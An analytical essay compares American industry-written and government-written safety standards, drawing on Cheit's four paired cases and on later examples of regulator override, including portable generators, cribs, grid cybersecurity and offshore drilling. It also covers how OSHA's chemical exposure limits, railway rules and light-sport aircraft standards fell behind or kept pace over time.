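After receiving a petition about space heaters in 1974, the Consumer Product Safety Commission first planned to ban unvented gas heaters. It seriously considered the oxygen sensor only in 1978, after a European manufacturer promoted it at a hearing. In later government tests, sensors set to trip at 18% oxygen tripped at between 18.2% and 20.4%. Carbon monoxide averaged 37 parts per million at that point, below the 50 that OSHA allowed in workplaces.

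Under pressure, the private committee agreed to require the sensor, but only once a "suitable and certifiable device" was available. The commission copied the technical requirement almost exactly and added a deadline. Staff at the gas laboratories privately doubted that the sensor would ever have become compulsory otherwise.

The federal rule overrode state and local bans on the heaters, and by mid-1983 the commission faced more than two dozen requests for exemptions. It revoked the rule, but by then the sensor was standard equipment and the private standard required it, so the government's contribution survived. The number of lives saved is unclear. The commission blamed the heaters for about seventy deaths a year, a figure the industry disputed, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that officials had exaggerated the benefits. Cheit thought any exaggeration was probably small and judged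 both standards reasonable.

### How the maxim fared

| Hazard | Public standard | Verdict | Private standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain elevators | OSHA: act when dust exceeds 1/8 inch in priority areas | Reasonable | NFPA 61B: remove dust during operations | Too lax |
| Aircraft cabin fires | FAA: lavatory smoke detectors, more extinguishers | Too strict | NFPA 408: still more extinguishers, none with carbon dioxide | Too strict |
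| Woodstoves | Safety commission: labels and instructions | Too strict | UL 1482: construction, fire tests and labels | Reasonable |
| Gas space heaters | Safety commission: oxygen sensor by a fixed date | Reasonable | Z21.11.2: many requirements, with the sensor optional at first | Reasonable |

The maxim fits the government standards better than the industry ones. None of the four public standards was too lax, and two were too strict. Cheit thought officials had probably underestimated costs and overestimated benefits in all four cases. The private bodies showed no such pattern. Overall, Cheit judged one private standard too strict and one too lax. Lytton reads Cheit as finding that private standards err more often towards strictness, so that reading has to rest on individual clauses, such as the rules on electrical equipment in grain elevators.

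These verdicts do not show which sector demanded more. The safety commission's woodstove rule was rated "too strict" although it required little beyond a label, while UL's much stricter standard was rated "reasonable". In the requirements themselves, the government demanded more on grain dust and, because of its deadline, on carbon monoxide, while the private bodies demanded more on aircraft extinguishers and on nearly everything about woodstoves. The private bodies also covered the burns, fires and sharp edges that the federal heater rule left out.

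NFPA wrote both the most lenient of the eight standards and one of the strictest. Both sectors wrote overly strict standards for aviation, where Cheit found that politicians and engineers wanted every possible improvement regardless of cost. The hazard seems to have mattered at least as much as who wrote the standard.

### Timing, revision and style

Cheit found clearer differences in when and how the two sectors acted. The private standard came first in every pair, by more than fifty years for grain elevators. Testing laboratories usually write requirements before a product goes on sale, because the manufacturer needs certification. Agencies tended to wait for a disaster or a petition and then deal with a single problem.

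Private bodies also kept revising their standards, NFPA on a regular cycle and UL continually, while agencies treated a rule as final once they had issued it. The safety commission's staff learned of several faults in the woodstove rule but never seriously considered amending it, because writing it had taken so much effort. Cheit concluded that a lenient standard adopted early and then adjusted could do more good than a nearly ideal one that is adopted late and never changed.

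Regular revision has its own weakness, because a committee can always put off a difficult question until the next revision. The surface temperature of gas heaters stayed on the private committee's agenda for more than twenty years without apparent effect. In 1980 the grain committee postponed several controversial proposals for further study, then dismissed them five years later.

The sectors also disagreed about what a safety standard is for. Officials were more willing to protect people from their own mistakes, to ban products, to require technology not yet in general use, and to apply new rules to old facilities. Private bodies mostly assumed that people would follow the instructions. As far as Cheit could tell, nobody had ever suffered carbon monoxide poisoning from a heater used correctly. The private committee concluded that the problem lay with consumers, while a former safety commissioner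 called the heater "a dangerous product".

The private standards were longer and more detailed than the public ones in every pair, contrary to the common criticism that agencies dictate designs. OSHA's dust limit was performance-based, while UL and the gas committee specified details such as the thickness of metal parts.

### Why the sectors behaved differently

The staff's professions were one reason. UL had several hundred engineers and only a handful of lawyers, and the three private committees in the study included no lawyers or economists. Cheit found that engineers added generous safety margins with little thought for cost, as they did with aircraft extinguishers, but regarded careless users as someone else's responsibility. Agency staff, many of them lawyers, wanted a rule for every hazard and full compliance with every rule. One woodstove official dismissed the 85% compliance with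 UL's standard "because it says nothing about the other 15 percent".

Private bodies faced different legal pressures from public ones. Fear of lawsuits discouraged them from writing precise requirements, acknowledging that people misuse products, or adopting safety devices that might fail. Even improving a standard could be risky, because a plaintiff might use the new version as evidence that older products were defective. Liability can therefore weaken the text of a standard even while it gives firms a reason to make safer products. Private bodies also often cited antitrust law as a reason for caution. Cheit thought this fear was exaggerated, because no court had ever found that a safety standard itself, as opposed to an interpretation of one or a rigged vote, broke antitrust law.

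Agencies had less to fear from liability but had to defend their reasoning to judges. A court had struck down the safety commission's requirement for warning signs on swimming pool slides because the commission had offered little evidence that they would work. "We cannot go to court on engineering judgment," one of its staff told Cheit. UL could swing a steel ball from an angle that seemed about right, but an agency would have to justify the angle. Cheit suspected that this was why agencies tended to choose labels and deadlines, which need the least technical proof.

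The business of testing also helps explain why private standards were not always weak. UL doesn't have to wait for a consensus, because its own engineers write its standards and it starts using them before it seeks wider approval. A manufacturer that dislikes a standard often has no practical alternative to UL, because building codes call for the UL label and insurers and shops want it. But UL still needs the support of manufacturers as a group, and it has little reason to condemn a type of product that it earns money by testing.

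The threat of regulation had less effect than the theory of Maxwell and colleagues might suggest. It was the main influence only in the space heater case. The grain committee tightened its rules on ignition in 1980, partly in the hope of avoiding OSHA regulation, but would not accept a serious limit on dust even when OSHA's rule was clearly coming.

Private committees understood the products better, while government agencies knew more about accidents. Safety commission investigators reportedly had trouble telling vented heaters from unvented ones. But the commission collected injury reports from 71 hospital emergency rooms, whereas the gas industry's reporting network passed just one report to a standards committee in 1985. Private bodies had little reason to gather such data, because competitors could benefit from it and plaintiffs could use it in court. Government laboratories also did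 stove and sensor research that no private body would pay for.

### How much weight the study can bear

Hutter, reviewing the book and two others in *Regulation*, observed that academics had only recently begun to study how law regulates business. Lytton still used the book in 2014 to counter the "lowest common denominator" argument, and one strict private standard is enough to show that the argument does not always hold. But the study cannot show how often private standards are strict, because Cheit did not pick his four pairs at random, and four would be too few even if he had.

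His selection of cases probably favours the private side, because he chose well-regarded private organisations, while a struggling agency supplied half of the public cases. The gas laboratories were a partial exception to his rule against including trade associations. A trade association owned them, but a separate committee formally wrote the standard.

The verdicts also depend heavily on Cheit's judgment. He said he would give standards the benefit of the doubt, yet he relied on the opinion of fire safety engineers to place the FAA's rule outside the zone of reasonableness. The rule would still pay for itself if only half the expected fires occurred. If he had called it reasonable, three of the four public standards would have passed, compared with two of the four private ones. Much of his evidence about motives comes from unnamed interviewees, whose accounts other researchers cannot easily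 check.

The pairs were also not fully independent. The safety commission considered the private standard when writing each of its two rules, and the private bodies changed their texts in response. The government therefore deserves some of the credit for UL's better labels and for the heater committee's sensor.

The setting also limits the findings. All eight standards were American and were developed under unusually active courts and strong product liability law. The private bodies also gave a say to groups other than manufacturers, including the insurers and firefighters on NFPA's committees and the gas utilities, which had to send their own employees into homes after accidents. A consortium in which only the regulated firms have votes lacks that broader input, and it resembles the trade associations that Cheit left out because he expected them to do worse.

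## Are industry standards stronger when a regulator can override them?

In Cheit's study, the threat of a federal rule influenced the gas heater committee but not the grain elevator committee. The federal agency in each case could issue its own rule but could not change the committee's text. Some other American regulators have more legal power than this to override an industry-drafted standard, by rejecting, tightening or replacing it, and some have less. Consumer products, electricity and offshore drilling show how much the degree of override power matters.

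### The 1981 deference rule

Since 1981 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has had to defer to a voluntary standard that is adequate and likely to be widely followed. The statute sets no numerical threshold for either condition. An industry that wants to avoid a federal rule therefore needs only an adequate standard, and this law gives it no reason to go further.

Portable generators are an example of how the rule works in practice. They emit carbon monoxide at hundreds of times the rate of a petrol car, and people die when they run one in a garage or basement during a power cut. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023), a proposed rule, reports at least 1,332 deaths from 2004 through 2021, or about 74 a year.

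The commission published its first notice on the subject in December 2006 and then paid for research on a low-emission prototype. In November 2016 it voted 4 to 1 to propose emission limits. The industry had lobbied hard against them, according to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Is Scuttling a Rule That Would Save People*. Staff estimated that the limits would cut emissions by about 75% for the smallest generators and 90% for the largest.

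Two private standards followed the proposal within 18 months. UL had convened a panel on generators in 2002 but didn't publish its first carbon monoxide requirements until January 2018, in the second edition of UL 2201. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA), a trade association, began work on the hazard only in late 2016 and published its standard, G300, in April 2018. The timing suggests that the proposal prompted both bodies to act, though their standards weren't equally strict.

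| | UL 2201 (2018) | PGMA G300 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on carbon monoxide emitted | 150 grams an hour | None |
| Shut-off level, 10-minute average | 150 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Shut-off level, single reading | 400 parts per million | 800 parts per million |
| Deaths remaining in a simulation of 511 | 0.04 | 68.5 |
| Share of deaths averted | 99.99% | 86.6% |
| Estimated compliance, 2022 | 5% | 30% |

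The death estimates come from a simulation that CPSC ran with NIST. The agencies took 511 real deaths from 2004 to 2012 and modelled how the carbon monoxide would have spread if the generator had met each standard. The roughly 140,000 runs covered 37 house designs, three detached garages and 28 kinds of weather. UL's emission limit helps because a cleaner engine releases less gas before the sensor reacts, and because the carbon monoxide level in a victim's blood can keep rising for hours after the engine stops.

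The simulation probably overstates G300's effectiveness slightly. A generator running outdoors can kill people inside a house without setting off its own sensor. Such cases made up 2% of the simulated deaths but 6% of the deaths in CPSC's records.

UL's near-perfect score also depends on the simulation's assumption that every shut-off system worked. UL 2201 had no requirements for how to build the system, for a self-check to catch a failed sensor, or for notifying the user after a shut-off. G300, the trade association's standard, had worse rules for when the system should act but better rules for keeping it working. It had requirements in all three areas and also required protection against tampering.

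Low compliance caused more deaths than the difference in strength between the two standards. CPSC's estimates of effectiveness imply that about 20 of the 74 people who died each year would have lived if the generators involved had complied at the rates estimated for 2022, with 25% meeting only G300 and 5% meeting both standards. If every generator had met G300, about 64 would have lived, and if every generator had met UL's limits, almost all of them would have. Moving from the 2022 rates to universal compliance with G300 would therefore save about 44 more people a year, and moving from there to UL's limits would save about 10 more. These figures assume that owners of non-complying generators run the same risks as everyone else, and they ignore the years that old generators stay in use.

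The industry disputes the compliance figures. PGMA told the commission that over 68% of the generators its members shipped met the shut-off requirement at the end of 2022, and it later put the figure at 99%, according to Industrial Supply's *Revised ANSI/PGMA standard reduces CO risks*. CPSC responded to the 68% figure that PGMA's members are a small fraction of manufacturers, though they account for a substantial share of sales. If compliance across the whole market has risen to about 99%, most of the remaining benefit of a federal rule would come from the emission limit.

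CPSC's 2023 proposal combined the two private standards. It took the emission limit and shut-off levels from UL 2201 and most of the reliability requirements from G300, then tightened some details. For example, the warning indicator would have to light up and be at least 0.4 inches across, whereas G300 had set no size. CPSC estimated that the rule would prevent 2,148 deaths over 30 years and return more than $7 in benefits for every dollar of cost. It put the benefits at $273 per generator, which implies a cost of about $39 each.

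The proposal prompted another revision. In 2023 PGMA lowered G300's single-reading limit from 800 to 600 parts per million but left the 10-minute average at 400, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2024). Both limits are still well above UL's. PGMA also urged consumers to ask Congress and the commission for "no government mandate on industry".

Twenty years after its first notice, the commission does not appear to have finished the rule. According to CPSC's November 2025 *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, staff were still considering whether to adopt the two private standards and planned to send the commissioners a data-release notice in May 2026. CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* lists nothing on generators between 20 April and 6 August 2026. One option on the commission's list would let manufacturers comply with either UL 2201 or the 2023 edition of G300. Most would presumably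 choose G300, which is less demanding, so the government would be giving legal force to the trade association's limits.

In September 2025 the commission withdrew four other proposed rules, the oldest from 2009. They concerned table saws, aerosol dusters and off-road vehicles, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Product Safety Proposed Rules Withdrawn* (2025). Richard Trumka, a commissioner whom the administration had fired, said that the table saw, duster and generator rules had been ready in 2025, as Product Safety Letter's *Trumka Faults CPSC for Taking Non-Independent Stance* (2026) reported. A standards committee that expects the agency to drop its proposal has little reason to strengthen its own standard in response.

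### Window cords

The commission did finish a rule on window cords, but a court struck it down. About nine children under five strangle on the cords of blinds and curtains each year, by CPSC's count. The industry's 2018 standard, written by the Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA), required products sold ready-made from stock to have no operating cord, a cord that a child could not reach, or one shorter than eight inches. WCMA (2022) estimated that stock products made up about 80% of the market. Custom-made products came without cords by default, but a customer could still order one.

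CPSC (2022) proposed to hold custom products, which the industry had partly exempted, to the same requirements. The commission was applying the industry's own solution for making blinds safe, not claiming to know a better one.

The commission issued the final rule in November 2022, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated it the following September. Public Citizen's *DC Circuit Vacates CPSC Rule on Window Covering Cords* explains that the judges found the commission had relied on injury data without disclosing it for comment. They rejected the argument that it had ignored the industry's revisions to the voluntary standard. Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023) adds that they faulted the rule's effective date but accepted the commission's analysis of the 2018 standard. The commission therefore lost on procedure, even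 though it had met the test that Congress designed to protect voluntary standards.

The court left the commission free to try again. By January 2026 the commission planned to use a shorter process, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan and Commission Nominee* (2026). This process lets it bar products that visibly fail a consensus standard, so violations are easy to spot at a port. The process gives the industry's standard legal force, but the commission cannot use it to add stricter requirements. The strength of any such rule therefore depends on what the manufacturers agreed to when WCMA revised its standard in 2022.

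### Infant products

Congress reversed the presumption for infant products in section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The commission must issue a mandatory standard for each type of durable infant or toddler product, such as cribs, high chairs and strollers. The U.S. Code's *Standards and consumer registration of durable nursery products* requires each rule to be "substantially the same as" the voluntary standard, or more stringent if that "would further reduce the risk of injury". The commission can therefore go beyond the industry's text without first proving it inadequate. It follows the ordinary procedure for federal rules and does not have to make the special findings on costs that a generator rule needs.

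CPSC says it has issued 28 rules under section 104. It is harder to determine how many were stricter than the voluntary standard, because the commission's descriptions don't clearly separate those rules from the rest. For example, CPSC (2011) called its toddler bed rule "largely the same" as ASTM's standard "but with several modifications". Anyone counting the stricter rules would have to decide whether each modification demanded more or only clarified the text.

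Even an exact count of overrides could mislead, as cribs show. In a traditional drop-side crib, one side slides down so that a parent can reach the baby. That side could come loose and trap a child, and manufacturers recalled millions of these cribs. CPSC (2010) described the federal rule of December 2010, which many people remember as the ban on drop-side cribs, as substantially the same as ASTM's standards. ASTM's committee had already excluded the traditional drop-side design, but it did so after the 2008 Act, when members knew that their text would become the basis of a federal rule and that the commission could tighten it. A count would include no override here, although the power to override may well have influenced the committee.

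The federal rule mainly extended the standard's reach, through two requirements that ASTM could not have imposed. From June 2011 it was illegal to sell a crib that failed the standard, even second-hand, and hotels and child-care centres had until the end of 2012 to replace theirs.

Infant sleep products are a clearer example of a stricter rule. ASTM's standard for inclined sleepers allowed a surface tilted by up to 30 degrees, steep enough for a baby's head to fall forward and block the airway. In 2021 the commission set a maximum of 10 degrees and extended its rule to sleep products that no existing federal standard covered. A manufacturer of cardboard baby boxes sued, and in 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Finnbin v. CPSC*, a year before it vacated the window cord rule. The court decided the two cases on different issues, so they don't prove that section 104 rules are more likely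 to survive a legal challenge, but the commission did have fewer findings to defend under section 104.

The Act also addresses the problem that citing a private standard normally ties the law to one edition. When a standards body revises an infant product standard, it must notify the commission. The new edition becomes mandatory 180 days later unless the commission decides within 90 days that it does not improve safety. For smaller cribs, the commission accepted a revised ASTM standard but excluded requirements meant only for play yards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Mandatory Safety Standards for Baby Cribs Updated*. The regulator can therefore block a weaker edition and accept a better one with little work.

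### Electricity

Congress allowed the power grid's regulator to reject industry standards but not to write them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private body. Utility employees do most of the drafting of its standards, and the industry approves them by ballot. Under a 2005 law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a NERC standard, which makes it binding and enforceable with large fines, or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject. The law tells FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

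FERC used these powers together in January 2008, when Order 706 approved NERC's first eight mandatory cybersecurity standards and ordered changes to them. The standards had let utilities use "reasonable business judgment" in deciding how to comply and, in places, accept a risk instead of dealing with it. FERC told NERC to remove both provisions and to put exceptions for technical difficulty under outside supervision. Provisions like these can make a mandatory standard nearly optional, so the changes mattered more than modestly tightening any one limit would have.

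NERC made the required changes in stages, and FERC eventually set a deadline of March 2013 for the rest. Utilities did not have to meet the resulting edition until July 2016, more than eight years after the order. In the meantime, FERC could refuse a draft or demand another, but it had to wait for the industry's committees to write one.

A physical attack brought a much faster response. In April 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

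The Metcalf standard requires owners to identify their most critical substations and control centres, assess the threats to them and write a security plan, with outsiders reviewing the work. It is management-based, so it doesn't specify a wall, a camera or a response time. FERC's order had asked for those three steps, so the industry's drafters were not solely responsible for this approach. FERC had NERC remove "widespread" from the description of the grid failures that make a substation critical, because the word could have excluded too many sites. It also considered letting government officials add substations to an owner's list, but dropped the idea.

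In 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the cybersecurity standards with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary federal guide to managing cyber risk. Its report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, rated how well the standards addressed 12 categories in the parts of the framework about identifying risks and protecting systems. The standards fully addressed one category (controlling who has access), substantially addressed two, partially addressed seven and did not address two (an organisation's business environment and its strategy for managing risk).

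These ratings measure coverage better than strictness, because a utility can be fined for breaking a NERC standard but not for ignoring the framework. Some of the missing material may also have little to do with reliable power. GAO's other criticism was more serious. Utilities had to meet the full set of standards only for facilities above certain thresholds, and GAO advised FERC to find out whether a coordinated attack on many scattered targets could defeat that approach. FERC agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which implies that these questions were still open after it had held override power for more than a decade.

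Critics thought FERC was too patient. Secure the Grid (2020), an advocacy group's site, carries a complaint that repeats GAO's finding and objects that a NERC supply-chain standard let each company choose which systems to cover. It also quotes Representative James Langevin, who told a hearing in May 2008 that he was growing "particularly concerned" by NERC, which he called a self-regulating organisation.

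### Offshore drilling

The offshore drilling regulator had more formal power than CPSC or FERC but made little use of it. Until 2010 that regulator was the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department. It could write its own drilling safety rules but relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association. It also collected the government's revenue from drilling.

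In the early 1990s the service considered requiring offshore operators to run formal safety management systems. API wrote a recommended practice for these systems, RP 75, and the service left it voluntary. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a vast oil spill. Six months later the Interior Department made RP 75 mandatory. The department had had the power to do this all along, and API's text had been available for about 17 years.

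In January 2011, a presidential commission on the disaster concluded that API's ability to set reliable drilling standards was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist and public policy advocate" (quoted in ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission the American Petroleum Institute is compromised*). The commission also reported a complaint that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator" that nearly every operator could already meet. The government had based its own rules on API's standards, so its rules had the same weaknesses.

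API objected the same day. Its upstream director, Erik Milito, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*) and said the industry had already taken significant steps to improve offshore safety. Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around* reported that API was also developing a safety programme for deepwater operations.

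Milito had a point about the single incident, since one blowout cannot show how safely the other operators were working. But the conflict between lobbying and writing standards existed before the explosion. The commission wanted the industry to create a safety institute separate from API, somewhat like the nuclear industry's association. In 2011, API instead set up its Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

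### What override power changed

Regulators had the most effect on whether a standard was binding and whom it covered. They extended the crib standard to second-hand sales, removed the loopholes from NERC's cybersecurity standards and made API's management practice compulsory. They changed a standard's limits less often. The 10-degree maximum for infant sleep products is the clearest example of a stricter limit that took effect, while UL's far better limits for generators remain voluntary. Even when regulators overrode a standard, they usually worked from industry's text, so a hazard that no committee had addressed was likely to stay unaddressed until someone outside forced action.

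Speed depended less on how much power the regulator had than on whether it faced a deadline or a recent shock. FERC obtained a physical security standard within eight months of ordering it, but its cybersecurity changes under the same law took more than eight years to come into full effect. Section 104 required CPSC to act, and the crib rule came 28 months after the Act. No law sets a deadline for the generator rule.

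These cases cannot isolate the effect of override power, because Congress did not grant it at random. It gave regulators more power over cribs and the grid, where infant deaths and blackouts had already created public pressure for stronger standards. That pressure might have led the committees to strengthen their standards anyway. The generator standards are better evidence, since both private bodies acted soon after a specific proposal and PGMA tightened its limit again after the next one. Each time, however, PGMA's limit was weaker than the agency wanted, and the agency has not yet required more.

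## Which requirements stay adequate for longer?

A requirement can be reasonable when it becomes law and inadequate twenty years later. American regulation of workplace chemicals, railways and small aircraft has a long enough record to show how this happens. In each case, regulators relied on texts that a private body kept revising.

### How the legal chemical limits froze

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private scientific association. Its first members were government officials, and academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. Since 1946 one of its committees has published "threshold limit values", the concentrations of airborne substances that the committee believes nearly all workers can breathe throughout a working life without harm. ACGIH is not an industry body like the American Petroleum Institute, but companies had more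 influence over its limits than its name suggests.

When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to turn existing standards into law without hearings or public comment. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), the agency took about 400 limits from ACGIH's 1968 list, which already applied to government contractors, and about 25 from the American Standards Association, the forerunner of ANSI. A Senate report called it "essential that such standards be constantly improved".

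Improving the limits was much harder than adopting them. Once the two years were over, OSHA had to invite comment on each new limit and hold a hearing if anyone asked for one. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit of 1 part per million (ppm) for benzene because OSHA had not shown that workers faced a "significant risk" at the existing limit of 10 ppm. OSHA must also show that employers can meet a new limit with available or foreseeable technology, and that the cost will not threaten the industry's survival. ACGIH considers only health, and it can lower a limit as soon as its committee is persuaded.

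Shapiro and McGarity, in *Reorienting OSHA*, counted only 24 OSHA rules on individual substances in the agency's first 17 years. By then, ACGIH recommended limits for about 200 chemicals that OSHA did not limit, and stricter limits than OSHA's for about 100 more. They blamed poor management in part: OSHA had seven heads between 1971 and 1988, and the post was empty for a total of about 29 months. But they thought outside constraints mattered more. OSHA has to find the data for a new exposure limit itself, and a firm facing the limit saves money every month it is delayed. A drug company, by contrast, has reason to supply data quickly because it cannot sell a new drug until the government approves it.

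### The 1989 update

In 1988 OSHA tried to catch up by proposing rules all at once for more than 400 of the substances for which ACGIH's current list had a new or stricter limit. The final rule of January 1989 covered 428 substances. It lowered 212 limits and created 164, and according to OSHA (1993) it also left 51 unchanged and raised one. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

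Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, both sued. The industry groups argued that OSHA had handled too many substances too quickly to justify its limits. The AFL-CIO argued that the same haste had made the limits too weak, and that OSHA had ignored substances for which ACGIH had no stricter limit. Together they challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but in July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule.

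In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations* (Justia), the judges allowed OSHA to regulate many substances in one rule but required each limit to "stand independently" on its own evidence. They found that OSHA had usually summarised a few studies and then announced a limit, without estimating how many workers would fall ill at the old limit or explaining why the new one was right. For bismuth telluride, it appeared to rely on a single study in which animals had suffered almost no effects at several times the new limit. For aluminium welding fumes, it cited no studies. OSHA said it had added safety margins but did not explain how it had chosen them. It had also assessed costs for broad sectors, which could hide ruinous costs to a small industry.

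Some limits failed for the opposite reason. OSHA acknowledged that its new limit for vinyl bromide would still leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers exposed over their careers, although it has generally treated one death per 1,000 as clearly significant. OSHA said it lacked the time and resources to set a lower limit, but the court did not accept that explanation.

The court's reading of the evidence is hard to fault, but its remedy had the strange effect of sending employers back to the 1971 limits. OSHA had never had to prove anything to set those limits, but it had to meet a burden of proof to replace them. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the reasoning "was not incorrect, but the outcome was extreme and unfortunate". She wanted the unchallenged limits to stay in force while OSHA reconsidered the others.

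OSHA tried again on a smaller scale in 1995. It started with 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20 and then to seven, and studied them for several years, but issued no rule. Exposure to some of the seven had fallen since 1989, partly because firms had voluntarily improved their controls, and OSHA lacked the resources to analyse the rest. In 2015, 95% of its exposure limits had not changed since 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), and the agency's head called them "dangerously out of date".

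### How far apart the lists are now

For example, the federal limit for toluene, a common solvent, is still 200 ppm. ACGIH lowered its own limit to 20 ppm in 2006 to protect workers' colour vision and reduce the risk of miscarriage, according to OSHA's *Occupational Exposure Limits*. The next figures, from OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*, compare the federal limits with those of California, which enforces its own, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency that can only recommend limits.

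| Substance (average over a shift, ppm) | Federal law | California law | NIOSH recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| Carbon disulfide | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethylene dichloride | 50 | 1 | 1 |

All three federal figures come from American Standards Association texts of 1967 to 1969, so the freeze also affected limits that did not come from ACGIH.

The best measure of the drift across ACGIH's whole list comes from *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor on the Adoption* (2019), in which FACOSH, a federal advisory council, compares the 1968 and 2011 editions. Over those 43 years, ACGIH lowered more than 200 limits and raised about six.

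A requirement can also become outdated in how it measures a hazard. FACOSH points out that OSHA's noise limit is 90 decibels over eight hours and that the permitted time halves with every 5 extra decibels. NIOSH recommends a limit of 85 decibels over eight hours and halves the time with every 3 extra decibels. At 100 decibels, therefore, federal law allows two hours a day, while NIOSH recommends no more than 15 minutes.

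California's limits are government-drafted and legally binding, and its toluene limit is stricter than ACGIH's. Government authorship therefore cannot explain the federal freeze, and the procedure for changing a federal limit explains it much better. Limits exempt from that procedure can still become outdated. NIOSH's toluene recommendation dates from 1973 and is now five times as high as ACGIH's limit.

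### Were the private limits any good?

A limit that changes often is not necessarily well founded. In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) reviewed the explanations ACGIH had published for just under 600 substances. They judged that unpublished communications from companies had been important for 104 of the limits and the only basis for 15. They could find written copies of far less than half of this material, some of which had reached the committee by telephone.

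Company employees also did some of the committee's work. From the early 1970s, toxicologists and hygienists from Dow and DuPont were primarily responsible for reviewing the evidence on many of their employers' products. One long-serving member, Hervey Elkins, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits well above the levels at which their own plants took action. He cited the limit of 100 ppm for ethylene glycol, a concentration that volunteers had found intolerable within minutes or even seconds.

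Castleman and Ziem had to judge which communications were "important", and a limit based on company data isn't necessarily too high. The committee also had few alternatives to company data, since government and universities had little of their own. Its chairman had spent years asking companies for data, and in 1969 he called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic". But outsiders cannot check a limit if nobody can produce the evidence for it.

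Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the limits against the evidence ACGIH had cited. They found 158 sets of human data that reported both an exposure and how many people it had affected. Many showed effects in workers at or below the limit. The limits corresponded more closely to the exposures in the cited studies than to the amount of harm, which suggests that the committee had often endorsed whatever level industry had already achieved.

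ACGIH argued in its defence that critics had mistaken the purpose of its limits. Its *TLV/BEI Policy Statement* (1988) describes them as guidelines for trained hygienists and rejects attempts to hold them to the requirements for regulatory standards. A past chairman of the committee, quoted by Roach and Rappaport, maintained that no serious harm had occurred at or below the limits. In *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (1994), Castleman and Ziem objected that ACGIH had since revised its explanations without changing the limits, and still kept its committee's minutes private. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) now calls for limits based on peer-reviewed research and a process free of conflicts of interest. If the committee follows it, a company's employee could no longer take charge of the evidence on that company's product.

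The point about purpose is fair, since ACGIH never asked to write the law, but it doesn't help a worker whose legal protection is one of ACGIH's old guidelines. The criticism is also no reason to prefer the federal limits, because OSHA copied most of them from a list that the same committee drew up in the 1960s, when it depended even more on what companies chose to tell it.

### Railways

For railways, the most specific estimate of the lag comes from the Reason Foundation's *Policy discussions around rail safety regulation should consider the role of standards*, which concludes that the law is roughly ten years behind the industry. The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade association, publishes nearly 750 standards and recommended practices, with a median revision year of 2012. The Federal Railroad Administration cites more than 150 private standards in its rules, with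 a median edition year of 2001. The foundation is a libertarian think tank, and it was arguing against two rail safety bills that followed the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio.

It concedes that this is "not quite a like-for-like comparison". The 750 texts make up the trade association's whole manual, while the 150 are a selection from several organisations, so the calculation does not match each cited edition with its own successor. An edition's age also doesn't show how strict it is, because a revision may tighten a requirement, loosen it or correct a misprint. The estimate is decent evidence that federal rules cite old editions, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that trains are less safe as a result.

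One example from the same article compares requirements directly. In 2013 the trade association revised its definition of a "key train", a train whose hazardous cargo calls for special precautions. A comparable 2015 federal rule covered fewer types of trains, even though it followed a recommendation to adopt the industry's practices.

The railroad regulator has a faster procedure for updating brake standards. The industry can ask it to adopt a revised text, and the public then has 60 days to comment. If nobody objects, the new text takes effect 15 days after the comment period ends. If anyone objects, the agency decides on the request, "normally within 90 days", but missing that date has no consequence, so the procedure works best for uncontested changes. Most of the regulator's other rules have no such procedure.

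### Small aircraft

The aviation regulator, the FAA, went further than either of these agencies and took much of the technical detail out of its own rules. In 2004 it created a category of "light-sport" aircraft with no more than two seats and, for land planes, a maximum weight of 1,320 pounds. A committee of ASTM International wrote the design and production standards, and the FAA decided whether to accept them. The manufacturer signed a statement that its aircraft met the standards, instead of getting the FAA to approve each design as makers of conventional aircraft must.

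The arrangement dealt well with the problem that OSHA had failed to solve. When ASTM revised a standard, the FAA could accept the new edition by publishing a notice, without rewriting the regulation. The FAA could also reject a revision, so the committee could not change the requirement in force by itself.

The light-sport system was weak at checking compliance. The FAA assessed light-sport manufacturers in 2008 and 2009, and its 2010 report found that most of those assessed could not fully show that their aircraft met the standards they had signed for. A signed statement was therefore weak evidence of compliance, although the aircraft were not necessarily unsafe, because a sound design can have poor paperwork. The FAA concluded that it needed to be more involved.

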